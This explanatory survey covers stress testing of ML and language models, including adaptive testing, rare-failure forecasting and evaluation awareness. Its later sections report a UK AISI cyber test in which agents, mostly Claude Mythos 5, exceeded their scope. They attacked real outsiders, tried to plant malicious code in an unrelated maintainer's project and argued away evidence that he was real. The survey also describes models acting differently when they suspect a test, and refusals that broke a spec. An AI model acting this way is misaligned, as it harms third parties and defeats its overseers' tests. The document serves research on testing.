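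SMART can test only the examples in a data set. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) present AdaTest, which writes new ones. A person starts with a few test sentences on a topic, and GPT-3 writes dozens of similar sentences. A program runs these through the model under test and ranks the results, with the worst failures first. The person reads the first few, discards invalid tests and keeps the good ones, which GPT-3 uses as examples in the next round.

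Each round can bring the tester closer to a failure. One tester of a sentiment model started with "This is not good", which the model gave a 0% probability of being positive. The probability rose to 28% for "I didn't think the pizza was any good" and, two suggestions later, to 94% for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Twenty-four people with no technical background found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with a tool that showed the model's predictions while they typed. This group always used AdaTest second, so practice may explain part of the gain, though Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most.

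With AdaTest, developers retrain a model on the failures they find and then search again, because the first repair often creates a new shortcut. One sentiment model had wrongly labeled neutral statements about immigration as negative. After retraining, it labeled "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral, a mistake that another round of testing exposed. The repeated rounds seem to help beyond the repaired topics. On a separate set of difficult sentence pairs, a model that detects duplicate questions improved from 44.4% to 53.8% after AdaTest repairs, but fell to 32.9% when trained on CheckList's templates instead.

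*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar process to images. The system searches a large web collection for photographs that match a description, instead of creating new inputs, and a person labels the photographs.

### The likeliest path to a collision

Some failures need a series of events, such as two aircraft turning towards each other while one pilot responds late. Adaptive stress testing searches for such series in a simulator. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

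At each time step t, the simulator is in a state sₜ, and a disturbance xₜ, such as a turn, occurs with probability density p(xₜ | sₜ). The objective is to

maximise ∏ₜ p(xₜ | sₜ), subject to the final state being a failure.

A failure here means two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Without the likelihood term, the search would return useless results, because some failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment.

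A reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances and learns from a reward:

- at each step before the end, log p(xₜ | sₜ);
- at the end, a bonus if a failure occurred, or a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely path to failure has the highest score of all the paths that end in failure. The bonus must be large enough that any failure scores higher than a likely flight without a failure.

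The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft. Random simulation with the same computing time found none. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the aircraft told to climb was already below the other one when it began climbing. With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, the system told all three to climb at the same rate, a problem its developers already knew about.

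The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and then searched for the worst outcome, so these percentages are not accident rates. In nearly six million randomly simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision rate of about 0.017%. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters. Which paths count as most likely depends on the simulator. Some paths involved a pilot suddenly accelerating towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues consider this even rarer than their model implies, because the simulator leaves out the early warnings that pilots receive.

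A second version of the method runs two systems side by side and rewards a failure in only one of them. From 2,700 starting positions, the researchers found 10 near-collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with its predecessor, TCAS. The reverse search found 22 that occurred only with TCAS. These results agree with other evidence that ACAS X is safer overall, and they gave the developers specific cases in which the new system did worse.

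*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found more likely failures with deep reinforcement learning than with the earlier search algorithm. But because the program is rewarded for choosing likely events, it can end up choosing only those and never reaching a failure. Testers can guide it with the distance between a car and a pedestrian, but they do not always have such a measure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020), Koren and Kochenderfer found failures without such a measure by using an algorithm designed for problems where rewards give little guidance.

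### Conflicts between stated principles

A simulator can detect a near-collision automatically, but people often disagree about how a chatbot should have behaved. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between models to look for faults in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave.

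They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had three language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely cut costs by 50%, with no caveats, for a board meeting in 30 minutes. This process produced more than 410,000 requests. Twelve models answered them, and a language model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The disagreement on a request x is

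D(x) = the larger of the two values' standard deviations across the models.

The researchers counted a standard deviation of 1.5 or more as high. A standard deviation cannot exceed half the range, so at that level at least two models must be 3 or more points apart.

Three language models judged the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. This tested whether disagreement points to faults in a specification. The table shows the judges' majority verdicts on 1,000 requests from each group.

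| Requests | All five answers comply | None clearly complies |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The figures in the first column would fall even if the specification were perfect, because more varied answers are more likely to include a bad one. The last column is more informative, because if five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. For example, refusing a request for risky information can violate the principle of assuming good intentions, while answering it can violate a safety rule. The fault then lies in the specification, and retraining the model would not remove it. But at least one answer complied in about 95% of the requests with high disagreement among OpenAI's models, so disagreement is mainly useful for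 choosing which requests developers should read.

The number of real conflicts is uncertain because the judges often disagreed. Any two judges gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers. Among the requests with the most disagreement, all five answers failed for 9.7% when failure was decided by majority vote, but for 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough.

### Tasks that the same models fail

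Patterns across models can also help diagnose a single model. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) groups tasks mainly by which models fail them, giving little weight to the tasks' subject matter. The data cover 18 models and 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks. Saban kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model failed and sorted them into 25 clusters. Most clusters mix tasks from different benchmarks, so one may contain both general-knowledge questions and programming problems.

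To test the method, Saban left out one model at a time, built the clusters from the others, and tried to rank the clusters by how badly the missing model did on them. With 50 tasks spread across the clusters, the estimated ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true one, compared with 0.64 for 50 tasks spread evenly across the benchmarks and 0.34 for 50 random tasks. The advantage disappeared with 100 tasks, and with 500 a different method ranked the clusters perfectly. FailureScope is therefore most useful when only a few tests can be run.

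The clusters show which tasks models tend to fail together, but not why. GPT-5.4 named each cluster after seeing five examples, and these names need the same check on new examples as the students' descriptions of photographs. In *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2024) instead train a second model to predict large forecasting errors from measurable features of the input data, such as the strength of a trend. This makes the suspected cause easier to state.

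### Does the tester share the model's blind spots?

A model that helps to search for failures may overlook the same things as the model it tests. Domino provides the most direct evidence. Eyuboglu and colleagues grouped images using either embeddings from outside networks or the tested model's own representation. On natural images, using the model's own representation lowered the share of a group's top ten images that belonged to the true slice by nearly 15 percentage points. This makes sense, because a model that ignores a feature may not represent it, and a clustering program cannot then use it to separate images. The gap was much smaller when the model failed by relying on a misleading feature, which its representation would probably include.

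Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that an outside network's embeddings, if learned from web images, may make failures on underrepresented groups harder to find.

Rauba and colleagues tested their language model for a known bias by corrupting predictions for either white or Black people in simulated data. When they corrupted 1% of a group's predictions, SMART identified the right group as the worst 78% of the time in both cases. With 5% corrupted, it did so 98% of the time. The data check seems to prevent ethnic stereotypes from deciding the result. But the check can only reject bad suggestions, so it cannot find a group that the language model never proposed.

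The specification tests had a gap of this kind because the models that wrote the requests refused many prompts on sensitive subjects, which left too few requests about serious biological and chemical risks. Zhang and colleagues used three models as writers partly because each tended to write about different topics. All three were also among the twelve models tested, which makes shared gaps more likely.

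Comparing models cannot reveal a mistake that they all make. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the judges found that refusing broke the specification's rule about presenting any point of view. A search for disagreement would have missed this case. In Saban's data, every leading model failed the same 836 of the 1,253 difficult tasks. Those 836 tasks are 31% of the original set, a surprisingly large share for benchmarks on which such models usually do well, so some of these failures may come from faulty answer keys or scoring.

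Human testers have blind spots too. In the AdaTest study, progressives and conservatives wrote political statements that a filter wrongly flagged as toxic, both for their own side and for the other. People on the side a statement was meant to represent were about twice as likely to say they might post it if the writer was also on that side. Adding a human tester therefore helps most if that person knows the group whose experience the test is meant to cover.

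A check that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment can expose errors that a model and its judge share. Saban compared a language model's verdicts on attacks against AI agents with records of what the agents' code did on a network. For one type of attack, the success rate based on the verdicts differed from the rate based on the records by 73 to 100 percentage points.

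## How far a result carries over to real use

If neither people nor search programs find a failure, the developer still has to decide what this means for the model's future users, who will often use it under conditions that nobody tested.

### What a clean pass allows

If a model's true failure rate is p, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

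(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

If a model passes n stress-test trials without a failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on its failure rate. For 300 trials the bound is 1%, which still allows up to 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true number may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million uses would take about three million trials without a failure.

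The trials also have to be independent. If a tester tries 30 prompts ten times each, and the model either always or never fails on a given prompt, the 300 trials provide only as much information as 30, and the bound is 9.5%.

The bound holds only for inputs like those tested. Suppose a chatbot fails on every question in Welsh, and 0.1% of the questions in the test source are in Welsh. A random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no Welsh questions. If the developer launches the chatbot in a region where 20% of questions are in Welsh, it will fail on at least 20% of all questions there, even though the tester calculated the 1% bound correctly.

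### Forecasting rare failures

A model that answers a query safely once may answer it dangerously on another attempt, so counting failures discards information about how likely each query is to produce one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to predict failures that a test was too small to show. For each query x in the test, they estimate the elicitation probability p(x), the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then estimate how the highest of these probabilities would grow with more queries.

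Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues use a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maximums, which suggests that for large n

−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k).

They estimate the constants C and k from the ten queries with the highest probabilities. In the invented example below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries. The value of −ln Q in the second row is 0.75 times its value in the first, and the forecast assumes that every further tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.75 again.

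| Queries | −ln Q | Elicitation probability of roughly the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | 5.4% |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would probably have seen no failure. According to the forecast, though, a million queries will probably include one that produces the behaviour about once in 20 attempts.

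Many small probabilities can also add up. If each of n queries receives one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)).

If each of 500,000 independent queries has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is over 99%. Jones and colleagues found cases in their data where the overall risk was high although no single query was dangerous by itself.

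The tests used requests for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances, and Claude models that newer ones have since replaced. The method used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones.

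Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little computation but is only a proxy for useful instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. Their predictions of whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts were correct 75% of the time.

The forecasts depend on only ten values, so a different sample of queries can change them considerably. Jones and colleagues checked them for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, but popular models receive billions of queries a day. They also point out that attackers adapt, and they assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source. The method therefore helps when a test is smaller than the deployment, but it would not have revealed the problem with Welsh.

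### Frequency and severity

Even a perfect forecast of the failure rate would not show how much each failure matters. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) argue in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that ordinary testing treats all examples and all failures as equal, so a system with 99% accuracy may still have severe faults in the remaining 1%. They make the same criticism of many tests for distribution shift, which still estimate how likely an error is on some reference data. In one of their examples, misidentifying a pedestrian is a much more serious mistake for a self-driving car than misidentifying a can on the street.

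Their argument can be written as a sum over kinds of situation s:

expected harm per use = Σₛ P(s) × P(failure | s) × cost(s).

Suppose a car's vision system fails on half the scenes of each of two kinds and makes no other mistakes. The table gives costs in invented units.

| | Scenes per million | Failures per million | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can on the road | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
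| Half-hidden pedestrian | 10 | 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 |

The system's accuracy is 99%. Half-hidden pedestrians account for about one in 2,000 of its failures but 83% of the harm. A random test of 300 scenes has only a 0.3% chance of including even one such pedestrian, while 100 staged scenes would measure the failure rate on them to within about 10 percentage points.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues want developers to write separate tests for rare, harmful cases and to rank those cases by how severe they would be in the setting where the system will be used. They also recommend testing the model together with the other components it will work with, because errors can compound in ways that testing one component alone doesn't reveal. Their paper argues for these practices but reports no experiments. Developers still have to decide how bad each error is, which is hard because people can reasonably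 disagree about whether one error is ten or ten thousand times as bad as another.

### When the test is extreme

A critic can object that a test built around rare and extreme conditions reveals little about ordinary use. Such a test estimates P(failure | s) in the formula but gives no information about P(s). Jones and colleagues similarly argue that a program that looks for the worst possible prompt can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss common ones by searching in the wrong place.

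In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing whether AI agents could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the conditions were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these runs to its model Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 of the 122. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports AISI's comment that the test conditions do not reflect how the model is used commercially.

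The extreme test conditions are a good reason not to expect Mythos 5 to misbehave in 21% of its ordinary tasks, but a weaker reason to dismiss the result. The model targeted real people, so the failure had already reached beyond the test environment, although AISI found no resulting harm. Some of the conditions are also less unusual than they sound. iTnews notes that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, mainly for defensive security work, and without the safety filters built into its general-release model. Testers can find out how much the extreme conditions matter by removing them one at a time and checking whether the failures stop.

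### How long a finding lasts

A result can also stop applying because developers replace the model. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding they fitted a trend over the models' release dates and calculated

e = effect in September 2026 / effect in the original paper.

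One paper counted a finding as expired if the effect had shrunk to 20% or less of its original size. For example, a 2023 study found that 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake, so that finding would expire once the share fell to 11%. Recent models rarely invented citations when given the same prompts, though some still did.

| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
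| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, abandoning a right answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Trouble with two-step questions, social biases, obeying instructions hidden in a text |
| Persisted | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Favouring their own answers when judging, praising what the user likes, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

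The findings that expired were mostly failures of capability, while those that lasted mostly concerned preferences and judgment. The pattern has exceptions, since only three of the ten findings about models as judges or reviewers persisted or grew stronger. The percentages may not apply to less famous findings, because developers have the most reason to fix widely discussed failures. An expired finding can still be true of particular models, because the verdict depends on the overall trend.

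Most of the findings had faded or disappeared within 15 months of publication, and studies are often out of date when they appear. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median age of the models was already 474 days, or nearly 16 months. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) cites an April 2026 paper which concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain exam questions. That paper tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and its authors acknowledged this limitation.

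*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) suggests an easy remedy, which is to report the model and date with each result. "GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024" stays true, while "language models score 68%" can become false as new models are released. An old result may also remain the best evidence about the system it tested. A hospital that still runs a 2024 model should take the failures found in it in 2024 seriously, even if newer models don't share them.

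### Improvement or training on the test?

When a failure disappears, the models may have improved in general, or developers may have trained them on the published test. In real use, only general improvement would help with new inputs of the same kind. Training on published tests seems to be a problem. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, describes the retirement as the most visible sign of long-standing problems with such benchmarks, including test items in the training data and wrong answer keys.

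Repeating the original experiment on new models, as Queen and Zou did, cannot show whether the models have improved more generally or have only learned the test. That requires newly written items. If scores rise only on the old items, the models have probably learned the test. Similarly, the retrained network of Naik and colleagues seemed to learn one meaningless phrase but still made mistakes when given another.

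Without new test items, the type of failure gives some indication of whether a fix carries over to real use. A model can answer the best-known letter-counting question, how many r's are in "strawberry", by memorising one answer. Seeing the prompts in training would do little to stop a model inventing citations, because it has to name works that exist. The expired findings are also varied, including overlooking facts in the middle of long documents and refusing more questions in Arabic than in English. It seems unlikely that developers trained on the published test for every one, so general improvement probably explains a good part of the change. Developers may also have deliberately trained against a fault with many fresh examples, and that kind of repair should carry over to real use.

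General improvement can't fully explain the results, though, because three of the effects grew stronger while models became more capable. A newer model may therefore fail tests that the old one passed.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can also distort the results of tests of conduct, which check how a model chooses to behave. A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises, or acts as if it recognised, that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes how the model may then behave well because someone is checking, or badly because it has concluded that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

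Let a be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, r₁ its rate of misconduct in those runs, and r₀ its rate in the others. Then

measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀.

Suppose a model identifies 90% of test runs as likely tests. It never misbehaves in those runs and misbehaves in 10% of the rest, so the measured rate is 1%. In real use, where few runs would look like tests, the rate would be close to 10%. A larger test would reduce sampling error but not this underestimate, because the added items are also part of a test.

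Runs in which the model wrote nothing about being tested may give a poor estimate of r₀. They may be unrepresentative, since a model is perhaps most likely to become suspicious when the temptation is blatant. The model may also have suspicions that it doesn't write down.

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates cases where a model suspects that its abilities are being tested from cases where it suspects that its safety is. Models refused more requests in both cases than when they expressed no suspicion, although this doesn't prove that the suspicion caused the refusals. The paper warns that the overall rate of awareness can change while the part that matters for safety stays the same. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they state which kind of awareness was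 measured.

### The Mythos 5 investigation

After the July incident, AISI studied whether the same conduct would occur elsewhere. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and had described this person as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with a simulator that had no internet access, so no further attempt could reach anyone.

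They first changed what the model knew. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their earlier work and continue from the summary. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the challenge. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs even with all 16 clarifications. By the same reasoning as for a clean pass, the true rate in that situation is very probably above 88%. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

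Asking a model what it ought to do is an easy way to test its conduct, but here it would have predicted wrongly. Six of the seven models compared often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models, all from Anthropic.

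Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid argument that the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that let the model continue its task, and they call this a form of motivated reasoning. That interpretation is plausible but not certain, because the maintainer was real and the researchers may have been slower to notice bad arguments for the correct conclusion.

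They then ran eight models through 100 varied cybersecurity scenarios, which were also simulated. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
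| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Six of the eight models attempted the attack, so the incident was not peculiar to one model or company. The results for the other two are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be impractical, so its lack of attempts may reflect limited ability more than restraint. A more capable model with the same inclinations might go further.

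Claude Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 runs, made up of three attempts at each of 100 scenarios. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1%. If the scenario alone decides what the model does, the bound is 3%. Both figures describe its conduct only in these simulations. The later Anthropic models suspected a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2% of runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not say with confidence whether the later models behave better or are better at recognising such tests.

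GPT-6 Astra has the opposite problem, because in 89% of runs its output correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32% may therefore overstate what it would do on a real network, although the attacks still broke the rules of the task.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting misconduct as important evidence even when the model's output describes its surroundings as simulated. Mythos 5's output did so during the incident, but the surroundings were real. They also cite an OpenAI report that one of its models showed signs of believing it was in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal use. At that rate, a million real tasks would include about 7,600 in which the model might act as if its actions had no consequences. Misconduct in an obvious simulation is therefore direct evidence about those tasks and weaker evidence about the other 99%.
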